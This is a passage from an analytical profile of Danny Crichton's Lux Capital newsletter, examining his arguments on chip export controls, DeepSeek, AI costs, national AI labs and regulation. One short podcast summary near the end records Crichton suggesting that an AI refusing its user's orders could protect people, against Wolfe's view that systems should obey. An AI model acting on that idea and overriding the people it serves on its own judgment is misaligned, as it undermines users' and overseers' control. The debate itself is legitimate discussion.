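# Danny Crichton's Securities newsletter on AI, science and geopolitics

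## Danny Crichton's career and the newsletter he edits

Danny Crichton is a writer and editor at Lux Capital, a venture capital firm with offices in New York and Silicon Valley. He launched the firm's newsletter, Securities, in January 2022 and hosts its companion podcast. Since April 2024, both have been named Riskgaming after the role-play scenarios he designs for founders, executives and officials. His essays often discuss computer chips, China and AI, mostly as policy questions about what Washington should fund, restrict or leave alone.

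### From Korea's startups to Lux Capital

Crichton studied mathematical and computational sciences at Stanford University, where his thesis on the growth of computer science as an academic discipline won a medal for undergraduate research. In 2011 he won a Fulbright scholarship to South Korea. The Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank where he is a fellow, says in its profile *Danny Crichton* that he studied how the country's startup scene developed. The firm Lux Capital, in its own *Danny Crichton*, describes the same project as research on industrial policy (government action to build up chosen industries), which fits his later writing better.

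He has also been an early-stage investor at General Catalyst in Palo Alto and at Charles River Ventures in Boston and New York. At TechCrunch, a news site about startups, he was a correspondent in Seoul and then managing editor. Lux Capital says he wrote more than 1,000 stories and analyses there, including some on semiconductors and US-Asian technology relations, and launched Extra Crunch, a paid news service that reached seven figures in revenue.

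Crichton moved to Lux in November 2021 and explained why in *Danny Crichton Joins Lux Capital as Head of Editorial*. He argued that the gap between what Silicon Valley funds and what the world needs had never been wider. Valuations for mundane software were soaring, he wrote, while most venture capitalists avoided hard science and defence, even when investing in them would have served their own economic interest. He blamed fear of the unknown, of failure, of investing alone, and of having to invent a business model when a proven one was available. He wrote that venture firms had regularly tried to hire him but he had found their portfolios boring, and that Lux was the firm he had always wished existed.

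This is a thin account of venture capital. He gives no figures for the gap, and fear is only one possible explanation for it. A software company usually needs less capital and finds customers sooner than a company with a new drug or weapon, so a fund may prefer software for financial reasons. Lux Capital itself no longer describes its field as neglected. In *Announcing Lux Ventures IX*, from January 2026, it wrote that its conviction about frontier science had not changed since 2000 but that the world had "caught on".

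In the same essay, Crichton says he wanted to persuade the next scientist, engineer or founder to stop thinking about the insular world of Silicon Valley and work at the limits of knowledge, an aim that explains much about the newsletter. Scientists who take that advice and start companies will need investors such as Lux.

### The two meanings of "Securities"

Lux Capital sent out the first issue of Securities in January 2022 and called it a beta version. Crichton began with the week's bad news: Kazakhstan's president had ordered his forces to shoot protesters, the Omicron variant was overwhelming American hospitals, and snow had stranded thousands of drivers in Virginia. He then argued that security is the bedrock of innovation, the idea behind the newsletter's title. In his view, founders do their best work when they are healthy, workers and investors take risks when success pays and failure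 does not ruin them, and democracies keep the freedom to do any of this only if they can defend themselves.

The title also has a financial meaning, since a security is a tradable claim such as a share or a bond. Crichton called finance the other half of the title and wrote that the story of progress is bound up with the story of finance. Here he repeated his complaint from two months earlier that investors too often choose the company with the better sales operation over the one with the deeper technology.

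The pun does some real work. It joins two claims, that people need safety before they will take risks and that somebody has to pay for the risks they take. It is also roomy enough to admit almost any subject, from patent law to the James Webb Space Telescope, both of which turned up in that first issue. And it makes defence technology a condition of progress in general, which is a convenient thing to believe at a firm that backs weapons makers. (It may still be true.)

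Securities grew out of Lux Recommends, a reading list on science and complexity that Sam Arbesman, a scientist on Lux's staff, had built up over several years. Arbesman kept writing, and the first issue included a piece by Arbesman on research institutions. Arbesman argued that universities give tenure for only some of the activities that are valuable to science, so science needs new kinds of organisation that make room for the rest, including long projects, work across disciplines and software tools. Arbesman kept a public list of such organisations, the Overedge Catalog, and admitted to being fairly agnostic about which of them would succeed. This argument is Arbesman's rather than Crichton's, a distinction that matters throughout the archive.

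The newsletter first ran on Revue, a Twitter-owned service that Elon Musk shut down after buying Twitter. Crichton moved it to Lux's website. In Lux Capital's *The Lux Riskgaming Initiative*, he cheerfully told readers that Musk had deleted all their data, though Crichton himself had closed the site a day earlier. The issue also gave readers their first look at the scenarios.

### Who writes what

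The 20 April 2024 issue, Lux Capital's *Riskgaming*, is a useful one to examine because it has all the regular components and announces the change of name.

Crichton wrote the lead essay in the first person. He explains what a scenario is, who has played, and how he started with handwritten documents and some "pretty terrible" pictures from an image generator. He quotes at length from a profile in The Information by Margaux MacColl, who had played a union president in one of the games. Crichton also wrote the notes on two podcast episodes that follow the essay. In one episode, he talks with Arbesman about that month's solar eclipse. In the other, he talks with Josh Wolfe, Lux's co-founder, about the firm's latest letter to its investors, in which Lux made a case for investing in companies that maintain and repair things.

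The issue closes with six items under Lux Recommends. Arbesman recommends three, including a short story told from the viewpoint of an AI chip. Tess van Stekelenburg, one of the firm's investing partners, recommends a talk on Evo, an AI model trained on DNA. Crichton recommends the other two, an article on the diplomacy around Taiwan and one about the hardest-working turnstile in the New York subway.

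Most of the newsletter is easy to attribute. "I" is Crichton, and each recommendation comes from the person named on it. "We" takes more care. In Lux Capital's *Forecasting Futureforming*, which opens with news of the firm's $1.15 billion fund, "we" is clearly Lux, addressing founders it would like to finance. Lux Capital's *Napa Nights* has no column, only the reading list and a report on a retreat for the leaders of companies Lux has backed.

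The podcast is looser still, since most episodes are interviews and the thesis in the title is generally the guest's. Some others come from Wolfe's quarterly letters, as in Lux Capital's *The Titanic Lessons of VC with Josh Wolfe*, where Crichton hosts and Wolfe explains what Greek myths have to do with venture investing. Crichton has little or no part in some episodes. The episode list on the page of Lux Capital's *VC 101* (2022) includes several that Ian Curtiss, a freelance scenario designer, hosted while Crichton was away, and one from July 2025 that is mainly an Arbesman interview from a sister podcast, The Orthogonal Bet.

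### From Securities to Riskgaming

Crichton gave two reasons for the new name. The scenarios had grown in about a year from an experiment on patient New York founders into a programme with four games and hundreds of players. He also wrote that risk and decision-making had always been readers' favourite subjects. The most popular podcast episode was a lunch debate from May 2022 with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the former poker champion Annie Duke, the investment strategist Michael Mauboussin and Wolfe. Lux Capital announced that the newsletter and podcast would now centre on those themes and "fuel" the firm's live events.

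How far the focus narrowed is debatable. The 2025 podcast episodes deal with Estonia's digital government, American zoning, the CIA, farm security, film-making with AI and how to host a party. All of these could count as risk, much as they could once have counted as security. Crichton's work outside the writing changed more. He now had games to design and events to fill, and several podcast guests came on to discuss a scenario they had just played.

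The newsletter moved again in April 2025, to the publishing platform Substack and its own address, Riskgaming.com. Readers can subscribe separately to essays, event notices, interviews and Lux Recommends, all of which are free. Reletter's *Riskgaming by Lux Capital*, a directory entry from January 2026, lists 257 issues and three authors: Crichton, his Lux colleague Laurence Pevsner, and Dylan Patel, who writes about the chip industry.

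### What Lux invests in, and why it matters

A venture capital firm uses money from outside investors, known as limited partners, to buy stakes in young companies. It profits when another company buys one of them or one lists on a stock exchange. Lux has done this since 2000. The firm reported $7 billion under management in Wolfe's May 2026 letter, *Lux Q1 2026 Report* (2026). Bloomberg's *Lux Capital Raises $1.5 billion for Its Largest Ever Fund* (2026) reported that Lux's newest fund, at $1.5 billion, is its largest ever and that its targets include breakthrough science and national security.

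In defence, Lux's portfolio companies (those in which it holds a stake) include Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons; Hadrian, which makes precision parts; and Saildrone, which makes uncrewed vessels for monitoring the seas. In AI, they include Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models; Cognition, which makes coding agents; Together, which provides computing; and Sakana AI, a research lab in Tokyo. The AI investments rest on a bet, set out in Wolfe's letter, that the next trillion dollars of value will go to companies that work out how to do without the largest data centres.

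Crichton's job is part of this business. The *Lux Q3 2025 Report* (2025) counts 44 people at Lux Capital, ten of them investors, and lists media, content and Riskgaming among the specialist functions "serving the partnership and portfolio". Lux owns both the newsletter and stakes in companies that would be worth more if governments acted on some of his arguments. A newspaper columnist with shares in Anduril would have a similar conflict of interest.

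The newsletter and podcast have disclosed Lux's investment when a portfolio company is the news. In the first issue, Crichton recommended his own essay on scientific instruments, prompted by a funding round of about $518 million for Eikon, a company that builds live-cell imaging technology. He introduced it as news "out of the Lux portfolio". In November 2025, a co-founder of Runway, which makes AI tools for film-makers, came on the podcast, and the episode notes call Runway "a Lux portfolio company". Neither disclosure gives the size of Lux's stake.

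Arguments about policy get no such label. In a 2023 essay on chip export controls, the US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips to China, Crichton wrote that cheaper and more efficient AI models would open the field to startups and weaken the big technology companies. Wolfe described a bet close to this three years later. Lux Capital published the essay without mentioning its AI investments. Some of those came afterwards (the firm announced its investment in Sakana only in January 2024), so the present portfolio does not show what Lux held in 2023. But the conflict of interest hardly depends on any single holding, because a firm that makes its money by investing in startups gains when startups can compete with Google.

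Tax policy is a clearer example. In Lux Capital's *DC, Japan, and Space*, Crichton announced his Manhattan Institute fellowship and his first feature for City Journal, the institute's magazine. In the feature, he attacked three federal policies for slowing the technology industry's recovery. One was Section 174, a tax rule that made companies spread the deduction for research spending over several years instead of taking it immediately, as they once could. Such a rule hurts young companies that spend heavily on research, which are the kind Lux invests in. In May 2025 the podcast's guest was Bobby Franklin, president of the National Venture Capital Association, the venture industry's lobby in Washington, who discussed taxes, antitrust and securities rules. An August 2025 episode on European defence had another venture investor as guest, and its notes do not mention that Lux invests in defence.

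Lux's name is on everything, and regular readers will have seen the fund announcements and the retreat in Napa, so these interests are not really hidden. Having an interest also doesn't make an argument wrong. Crichton was writing about chips and trade at TechCrunch before he worked for Lux, which suggests that he already held these views. But the disclosures cover only companies, where the interest is easy to spot anyway. Someone who reads a single essay on AI costs or export policy through a shared link has to work out Lux's interest for themselves, and would do well to look for evidence from people with no stake in the answer.

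### Title and current status

Sources give different titles for Crichton because his title changed. He joined Lux Capital in 2021 as head of editorial, and Metacast's *Danny Crichton* (2024), the listing for an interview of 24 October 2024, still uses that title. By 24 November 2026, Lux Capital listed him as "Partner, Research" and editor-in-chief of all the media it owns. The Manhattan Institute's profile still gives his older title and calls the newsletter Securities, both of which are out of date. Arbesman, formerly scientist-in-residence, is listed as venture partner in Lux Capital's *Meet the people behind lux*.

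It is less clear whether he still has a newsletter to edit. The podcast put out about 45 episodes in 2025 and stayed weekly through January 2026. After a four-week gap, it released an interview with the venture capitalist Bill Gurley on 25 February, which was still the latest of 185 episodes in mid-November, according to *Riskgaming* on the podcast tracker Podstatus. The latest traceable issue of the newsletter is dated 17 March 2026. Because the newsletter used to appear weekly, the eight-month gap looks more like an end than a break, though there is no known announcement that either the newsletter or the podcast has ended. Wolfe was still interested in the games in May 2026, when that month's letter listed Riskgaming among the face-to-face occasions that should become more valuable as AI spreads.

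## His case against chip export controls and his wider view of China

Crichton makes his fullest argument about China in an essay he wrote for Securities in late May or early June 2023, Lux Capital's *Forcing China's AI researchers to strive for chip efficiency will ultimately shave America's lead*. The essay mentions a chip that Nvidia released in March 2023, and the same issue notes Henry Kissinger's hundredth birthday (27 May 2023) and a talk Josh Wolfe had given at Stanford that week, now online as Stanford eCorner's *Investing at the Cutting Edge* (2023). Lux's website has a stray copy of the essay beneath the newsletter's first issue, which makes it look as if it dates from January 2022. When Crichton wrote it, the American controls on advanced chips were less than a year old, and DeepSeek, the Chinese lab at the centre of most later arguments about them, did not yet exist.

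### From scarce chips to lost leadership

The essay came out of a private AI summit that Lux had just hosted in New York. The talks were off the record, so Crichton gave only his conclusion, that model efficiency would be the most important trend in AI over the next 18 months.

Crichton's argument started from the cost of training foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses), which had risen with each generation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had put GPT-4 at over $100 million, and some specialists expected a $1 billion model soon. Crichton saw a cheaper route outside the leading labs, where researchers were getting good results from smaller models with better training techniques and better data. He thought a new model of equal quality might well cost only tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to train.

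American companies could take both routes, though talent tended to go to the big firms, which had plenty of money and little reason to economise. China could take only the cheap one because Washington had barred the export of Nvidia's best chips, the A100 and H100, and Nvidia instead offered the H800, a version altered to comply with the rules. Chinese labs were short of computing power and would have to get more out of what they had.

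Crichton thought export controls would help China's engineers in the end. Efficient models can run on phones and other consumer devices, where the largest ones are too slow or too expensive, so whoever leads in efficiency gets to build the applications people use every day. American policy was therefore pushing those engineers towards the most valuable part of the market. He also argued that engineers generally become more creative when they can't get a technology.

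Crichton wanted America to dump chips on China instead, selling them so cheaply and quickly that no Chinese manufacturer could compete, even with Beijing's help. China had for years done the same with solar panels and electronics, selling them abroad at prices foreign makers couldn't match. The controls, he argued, had protected Chinese chipmakers from American competition in the world's second-largest chip market. He conceded that controls slow China's work on autonomous weapons and intelligence gathering, but he didn't think that was nearly worth losing the lead in AI.

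His alternative, flooding China with cheap H100s, would have run into a shortage. He noted in the same essay that American startups had only limited access to the chip. Nvidia had no reason to sell H100s to China at a loss when customers at home were queueing to buy them, so Washington would have had to subsidize the sales. Beijing could also have told Chinese companies to buy domestic chips whatever the imports cost. The H100s would also have reached the Chinese military, the one thing he agreed the controls hold back.

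Crichton acknowledged that it was "a big assumption" that China would put its entire weight behind efficiency. He did not mention a bigger weakness in his argument, which is that efficient methods are easy to copy. If a Chinese lab found a way to get twice as much out of every chip and published it, an American lab with ten times the chips could use the same method and would still have ten times the effective computing power. A Chinese lead in efficiency would last only while the methods stayed secret or the Americans didn't bother to copy them. Crichton did think big American companies were complacent about efficiency, but companies tend to become less complacent when a rival embarrasses them.

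### What DeepSeek shows

DeepSeek narrowly missed his 18-month window. It released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and within a week its iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. In *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) wrote that R1 was the first model to publicly match the performance of OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers. Ball did not think this invalidated the export controls.

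DeepSeek trained V3, the model beneath R1, in under three million GPU-hours at a widely repeated cost of $5.6 million, an estimate given by the National Security Data and Policy Institute (2025). That is about $2 per GPU-hour, which is a rental price. The estimate covers the final training run but not earlier experiments, salaries or the purchase of the chips, so comparing it with Altman's $100 million for GPT-4 overstates DeepSeek's savings. Crichton was still right that the price of a given quality would fall steeply, but his own figures were much too low, since even this partial cost is several times his "hundreds of thousands".

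It is harder to tell whether scarcity caused the saving. High-Flyer, the trading firm that owns DeepSeek, had already amassed 10,000 A100s in 2020, two years before the controls. The institute adds that DeepSeek later bought a substantial but unknown number of further chips ahead of the restrictions. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia H800s rather than Huawei chips, which RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) attributes to the smaller supply, lower quality and weaker software of Chinese chips. The H800 complied with the controls, and Crichton had covered it in only one sentence. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #19* described this kind of design as falling just below the controls' thresholds.

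So DeepSeek shows what a rich and clever lab could do under leaky rules, but it is much weaker evidence about a lab that is truly short of chips. Crichton's argument does get some support from the H800, which passes data to neighbouring chips more slowly than the H100 does. DeepSeek's engineers put a lot of work into getting around that limit, so on this small scale a restriction did force people to be inventive.

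RAND rejects the larger claim that controls backfire by making Chinese companies efficient. It points out that everyone in AI works on efficiency, including American labs with plenty of chips, and that this work produced small models such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) admits failures in how Washington carried out the controls but argues that they have still slowed China substantially. It compares chips to production lines. A factory with few lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many products or serve many customers.

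This is a good answer to people who took R1 as proof that the controls had failed, and it is a particular problem for Crichton. He was worried about mass-market applications, and an application in a data centre uses chips every time somebody opens it. He could reply that models on people's own devices escape that limit, but V3, the model that made his argument famous, was far too large for a phone and so wasn't the kind he was describing.

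Observers disagree about whether Chinese labs are more efficient. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* describes China as a leader in efficient inference (running a model after training) but, unlike Crichton, concludes that America should therefore restrict the chips suited to it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* finds no strong evidence that the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi K2 show an advantage in computational efficiency. It still considers applications the area China is most likely to dominate, because China is already better at most advanced manufacturing and at building infrastructure, and its government can override objections about lost jobs. Crichton may therefore be right that China will win in applications, but wrong that efficiency will be the reason.

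Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) supported Crichton's case, arguing nine days after R1's release that the controls may be speeding up China's progress because its engineers were learning to do more with limited computing. Both arguments have the same gap, since showing that the controls produced the efficiency would require knowing what DeepSeek would have built with all the H100s it wanted. It might have economised less, but it might also have built a better model. There is a similar dispute over chipmaking. Critics say the controls accelerated China's drive for self-sufficiency, while Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* replies that these critics have the problem "exactly backward".

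Crichton wrote that controls were likely to end America's leadership in AI. In late 2026, American companies still make the strongest models, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. That counts against his forecast so far, though he set no date. It doesn't settle whether the policy was wise, because nobody knows how large the gap would be if China had been free to buy the chips.

### Washington starts selling again

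By April 2025 Crichton was complaining less about the controls than about how erratically Washington ran them. In Lux Capital's *The Pessimistic Turn in Reindustrialization* he wrote "That's not a strategy" about the handling of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip. President Trump had reportedly allowed its export to China one weekend and reversed the decision by Tuesday. Nvidia announced a $5.5 billion charge, and its market value fell by more than $250 billion.

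A month later he discussed the ban on a podcast with Eric Tarczynski (2025), *Will the NVIDIA Ban Actually Slow Down China?* According to the episode notes, he explained how chips were still reaching China through places like Singapore, and said America might be unable to stop China from reaching parity. He also wanted policymakers to judge China by the quality of its models rather than by its supply of chips.

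These points don't fit easily with the 2023 essay, in which Crichton argued that the controls left Chinese labs short of chips and that the shortage made them efficient. If the chips get through anyway, the controls are a poor explanation for that efficiency, though they may still be a poor policy. His two objections, that the controls work but backfire and that they don't work, are each reasonable but contradict each other.

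The Trump administration has since allowed chip sales to China again, approving the H20 for export in August 2025. That month, Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argued, much as Crichton does, that cutting China off from American chips will make it build its own industry faster. An article in City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine, called the approval misguided. It argued that hardware is America's one undeniable advantage, that the country has nearly 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing resources, and that most of the capacity for the 2030s has yet to be built.

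In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, report that the administration still appeared committed to that course in April 2026. They argue that the export rules should aim to keep America's total computing power ahead, instead of trying to keep each chip a generation behind as they do now. If Washington used Crichton's preferred measure, the quality of the models, it would learn sooner that it had lost its lead but would have less to regulate.

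The new policy is closer to what Crichton wanted in 2023 than to the controls he attacked, but it is still far from dumping. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* describes sales to approved customers on conditions that include a share of the revenue for the government. That levy hardly makes chips cheaper. If Chinese chipmakers keep growing under the new policy, that won't refute his proposal, because nobody has tried it.

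### Protection and American industry

Crichton's 2024 essays on American industry mostly trace its weakness to domestic causes. In June he argued the side of "Reindustrialization isn't Possible" in a debate at Reindustrialize, a Detroit conference of about 500 founders, investors and manufacturers. He describes the event in Lux Capital's *America's reindustrialization dilemma*. After arguing that young Americans prefer office work because it pays better and is easier on the body, he asked the audience who would want their children to become welders, and every hand went up. He called the question "a stupid blunder".

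Crichton wrote that deindustrialisation was a deliberate strategy to move Americans out of low-margin work and that "it worked", citing income per head that passed $76,000 in 2022, double its 1980s level after inflation. That figure is output per head, an average that doesn't show much about how a laid-off worker in Youngstown fared, and he had opened the same essay by saying that deindustrialisation destroyed the middle class. He also can't show that closing factories caused the doubling without knowing what would have happened otherwise, and his argument about the chip controls has the same problem.

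He concluded that startups could not reverse the decline and only government could, through policies such as apprenticeships and funded industrial clusters. He thought it should begin with a single manufacturing hub, because it couldn't save ten Rust Belt cities at once, but he doubted that any president would choose one, since most of those cities are in swing states. His position was inconvenient for someone in his job, as Chris Power, the founder of Lux's portfolio company Hadrian, had opened the conference by calling for reindustrialisation in as little as three years.

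Many people in Detroit wanted trade barriers, and two weeks later Crichton answered them in Lux Capital's *America's mollycoddled industries*. He argued that protection kills American industries. A basic four-stop lift costs about $158,000 in New York and $36,000 in Switzerland, partly because the union's contract forbids forms of factory assembly that are standard elsewhere. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, had $450 million to replace 23 miles of overhead wire but replaced about seven. The people who profit from such arrangements will defend them, so reports exposing the waste change little. Crichton wanted to make the companies compete with foreign rivals instead.

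His examples involve building codes, union rules and bad management rather than tariffs, and the lift industry isn't much like a startup that wants a few years' protection from Chinese competition. South Korea, which he had praised two weeks earlier for supporting its industry, also protected its home market while it built up its manufacturers.

The 2024 essay is also hard to reconcile with his views on chips. In 2023 he feared that keeping Nvidia out of China would let Chinese chipmakers grow strong without competition, but by his 2024 reasoning, sheltered companies should grow lazy. He limits the later claim to Americans, so perhaps he thinks Beijing is better at disciplining the companies it protects, or that Chinese firms compete hard enough with one another. Either could be true, and his argument about chips depends on at least one of them, but he doesn't argue for either in the two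 essays.

His tone towards government changed in April 2025. At another conference, in Austin, the optimists of the year before were gloomy about Trump's tariffs, and Crichton wrote that "the narrative had walked over to my side". He now gave the Biden administration credit for having had a strategy and mostly competent people to run it, though he remained sceptical that supply chains would have come home. He reasoned, soundly, that a factory takes years to pay for itself, so it makes sense to wait when nobody can predict tariffs, interest rates or exchange rates. He asked for an industrial strategy that investors would expect to survive a change of president. He did not explain why America should want the factories back if, as he still maintained, there is little evidence that they would raise incomes. Others at the conference wanted them back to gain control over critical supply chains,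 a view he reported but did not argue for.

Lux Capital's *Pragmatic Powers*, from November 2024, is about American disunity after the election, though it opens with a Chinese saying about things that split into four and then five. Crichton compares the United States to a startup whose founders have fallen out, and calls for the flexibility that keeps good founding teams together.

Crichton discusses China itself more closely in Lux Capital's *The dangers of our rapidly narrowing understanding of China*, an October 2024 podcast interview with Randal Phillips, formerly the CIA's chief representative there. Most of the views are Phillips's. Crichton worried that understanding of China was narrowing because Beijing had closed off databases and frustrated private investigators, while fewer Americans lived in the country. He also guessed that Xi Jinping's turn towards control was partly a response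 to the discovery of a CIA network in China around the time Xi took power. Phillips, who ran the agency's China operations before then, largely agreed. Crichton's other guess was that China is building more nuclear missiles because corruption has left many of the existing ones useless, though Phillips had already said that people were still trying to work out the reason for the buildup.

That worry also applies to the chip essay. Crichton's argument about what Chinese engineers will do under pressure depends on knowing what they are doing now, and he made a big assumption about that.

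### Defence technology

Crichton criticises the defence industry most sharply near the end of his essay on mollycoddled industries. He wrote that five large contractors drain the government of money and leave it with depleted weapons stocks, while a startup like Anduril can deliver a product in weeks instead of years and for "pennies on the dollar". He noted that the House of Representatives had passed an $833 billion defence bill, while the 99 startups other than SpaceX in an industry ranking shared just over $4 billion in government revenue.

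That makes the startups' share look like half of one per cent. But a defence bill also pays for salaries, fuel and maintenance, so their share of spending on weapons and equipment must be larger. He gives no source for Anduril's speed or prices, and he doesn't say which procurement rules he would change. The choice of rules matters more in defence than in most industries because there is one main buyer. If the Pentagon won't buy foreign weapons, foreign competition can't put pressure on contractors, so the Pentagon would have to create competition through the way it writes and awards contracts.

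Crichton is more specific about manufacturing. In his piece on Hadrian, *No longer tolerating the decline of American industry*, he argued that rivalry with China and Russia in space raises demand for precision parts, and that America can compete only if automation makes them cheaper and lets each worker produce more. This argument is better than the one about Anduril because he identifies a bottleneck. He also concludes that Hadrian is building exactly what America needs.

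The essay on mollycoddled industries praised Anduril without mentioning Lux's stake. The November 2024 issue then promoted a podcast in which Wolfe interviewed Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, and said the company aims to always offer the best and most cost-effective products on the market. Further down, the issue introduced the robotics firm Physical Intelligence as "our portfolio company", a label it did not give Anduril.

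## His views on AI: costs, regulation, science and thinking

### Who profits when models get cheaper

Crichton's 2023 essay for Lux Capital on chips and China is also his main statement about who will make money from AI. He argued that if a foundation model costs billions of dollars to train, the value will go to Microsoft, Google and the few other companies that can pay. But if researchers learn to get much better quality for each dollar, startups can compete and the big companies will lose much of their leverage.

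The two cases rest on the cost figures he used to argue against the export controls: over $100 million for GPT-4, and perhaps only tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars for a new model of equal quality. He also warned that a model's size is a poor guide to its quality, and compared its parameter count (the number of adjustable values in it) to the megahertz figures that computer makers once advertised.

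Both have since happened. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* shows that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell from $30 to $0.10 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in three years, or nearly sevenfold a year. This is the price of using a model rather than training one, so it doesn't test Crichton's figure directly, but it matters to the many startups that build on somebody else's model.

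Meanwhile, developing frontier AI models has become enormously expensive. *Frontier AI Labs*, an analysis of investment in the leading developers, describes "extreme capital intensity", with venture capitalists and companies such as Google and Amazon putting tens of billions of dollars into startups that build foundation models. Not all of that money pays for training, but few startups of the kind Crichton had in mind could raise anything like it.

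The two outcomes Crichton treated as alternatives can coexist, because what gets cheaper is matching the quality of older models. If training costs also fell sevenfold a year, which they may not, a rival could match a $1 billion model for about $143 million after one year and about $20 million after two, but by then the original lab would be selling something better. A startup's prospects would depend on whether its customers need the best model. A company that sorts invoices could probably use last year's, but one that looks for security flaws in software before attackers find them probably needs the best.

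His list of winners needs revising too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started only in 2021 and isn't one of the giants he named, yet it has become one of the leading labs. Dubach points out that a customer can switch models by changing two lines of code, which makes it hard for any lab to hold on to the value it creates. Crichton didn't consider that high costs might keep newcomers out without making the established labs rich.

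### National champions

In January 2024, Crichton applied the optimistic part of this argument to countries. Lux had just led a $30 million seed round in the Tokyo lab Sakana AI. In *Why Tokyo's Sakana AI is pioneering a new vanguard of national AI*, Crichton (2024) opened with the investment and then, without a guest, argued for national AI models.

Crichton said AI companies grow out of local talent. DeepMind's founders met at University College London, Mistral draws on France's polytechnics, and Sakana could draw on the University of Tokyo. Governments had also spent a decade splitting up the internet. The European Union passed its own data law, South Korea required local businesses to hold its mapping data, and India banned TikTok. He expected governments to want their own share of AI. Because AI was "still in its infancy", a new way of building models could come from anywhere and quickly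 dominate the market.

The argument about new methods doesn't depend on the one about borders. A better model from Tokyo would sell in Ohio without help from the Japanese government. A model that survives because the law shuts out its rivals may be worse than theirs, and then it's hard to see why it would be at the frontier, where Crichton expected the national hubs to be.

He called himself an advocate of free and global competition, but said such barriers "actually create competition" by keeping today's winners from growing lazy. About six months later he told readers that protection kills American industries. Both claims could be true if barriers help a newcomer at first and make it complacent later. A government would then have to know when to remove them, and he didn't say how it would know.

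Sakana has done well for its investors. Sacra's *Sakana AI* reports that the company raised $135 million in November 2025 at a valuation of about $2.6 billion, and that Lux invested again. The investors also included the Japanese bank MUFG and In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of American intelligence agencies and is an unusual shareholder for a company that symbolizes technological independence.

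Sakana may not be a frontier lab in the sense Crichton meant. *Frontier AI Labs* puts it among "the rest". Crichton said Sakana was pioneering models "from the ground up", but some of its best-known work starts from existing models. AI Engineer, a conference organiser, describes a method that searches for useful combinations of existing models' layers and weights, and a product called Fugu that coordinates several models on one task. Sakana's research is original, and in 2026 Nature published its work on automating computational science. It also offers language models made for Japan. Sakana's business is sensible for a company that has raised $347 million in total, but it depends on other labs continuing to build large models.

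Crichton seems to have narrowed his view of which countries can lead in technology. In 2024 he said "any country has a shot" at technological leadership. The notes to Tech Today's *Deglobalization is Already Here with Danny Crichton* (2025) list among its topics why most countries will never build their own search engines or operating systems.

### Against regulating early

Crichton set out his position on regulation in Lux Capital's *Reckless Regulators*, from early November 2023. In the space of a week, President Biden had issued a long executive order on AI, 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration at a British summit on AI safety, and the EU had moved closer to passing its AI Act. Crichton concluded that regulators wanted to kill AI's future, and he suspected that Hollywood had frightened them. An aide had told Time that Biden found "plenty more to worry about" in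 a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI.

His more serious complaint was that Biden's order defined an AI model too broadly. Crichton summed up the definition as "Math, in other words". New York landlords commonly require an annual income of 40 times the monthly rent, and he counted that formula as a very basic AI model. He wrote that landlords adopted it because it applies the same standard to every applicant. He argued that if employers underpay people or break unions, lawmakers should go after the employers, whatever tools they use.

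He is right about the employers. The rent formula is a weaker example, because a rule that treats everyone alike can still exclude one group far more often than others if its members have lower incomes. The broad definition also mattered less than he implied, because the order's reporting duties for powerful models applied only to those trained with a very large amount of computation, so they would not cover a landlord's spreadsheet.

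He dismissed existential risk in a few lines, arguing that "AI is just supercomputers crunching numbers". That describes how AI works but not what it can do. A payroll system and a missile's guidance system both crunch numbers, but nobody would regulate them the same way.

Crichton's best argument for regulating AI slowly is that personal computing grew up with little global regulation, and early rules might have protected IBM and other incumbents from Apple and Microsoft. This fits his argument about costs, since compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies than on large ones. But he also wanted everyone to have access to the best models, including open ones that anyone can download. If something goes wrong, a company can withdraw a model from its own website but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded, so waiting to see what happens is riskier for open models than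 for closed ones.

Two weeks later he repeated the argument in Lux Capital's *Thanks for all the fish, err, turkey* to introduce a podcast panel called "Thanks for nothing, AI regulators". According to Lux Capital, the guests were the podcast host and investor Brian McCullough, the newsletter writer Matthew Lynley and Lux general partner Shahin Farshchi. They discussed regulation and whether open or proprietary models would win the market. The panel wasn't much of a test of Crichton's view, because two of the guests were investors and none was a regulator.

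Josh Wolfe made most of the claims in *Techno-Pragmatism*, a Lux Capital podcast conversation with Crichton from 1 December 2023, though they are easy to misattribute to Crichton. Wolfe rejected both full-speed optimism and the wish to stop, and wanted AI companies to regulate themselves while critics and competitors corrected their errors. He also sided with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argues that machines have no desire to dominate people. Crichton agreed that it was too early to regulate and said he was a little sceptical of the most extreme accelerationists, but he did not call for self-regulation himself.

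Wolfe and Crichton disagreed about whether machines should obey, though neither pursued it. Wolfe thought the real danger was a machine that refuses to do what its user asks, and that the remedy was to have plenty of other systems to turn to. Crichton brought up a French novel, *The Wizard of the Kremlin*, in which robots are frightening because they never rebel, so a dictator could rely on them for ever. A machine's refusal would then protect people. Wolfe replied that systems should correct errors but still do as they are told.

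Crichton then asked what would stop someone from downloading Ebola and printing it at home. Wolfe's remedy for refusals, trying other chatbots until one answers, makes this harder to address because a would-be poisoner can do the same. Wolfe trusted that scientists would find a counter to any threat and cited the speed of the Covid vaccine. Getting the vaccine to people took longer than designing it, as he conceded, and a virus spreads during that delay.

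The remark about rebellious robots is the closest Crichton comes to discussing alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend. He has no known essay on the subject.

### Bioweapons and censored models

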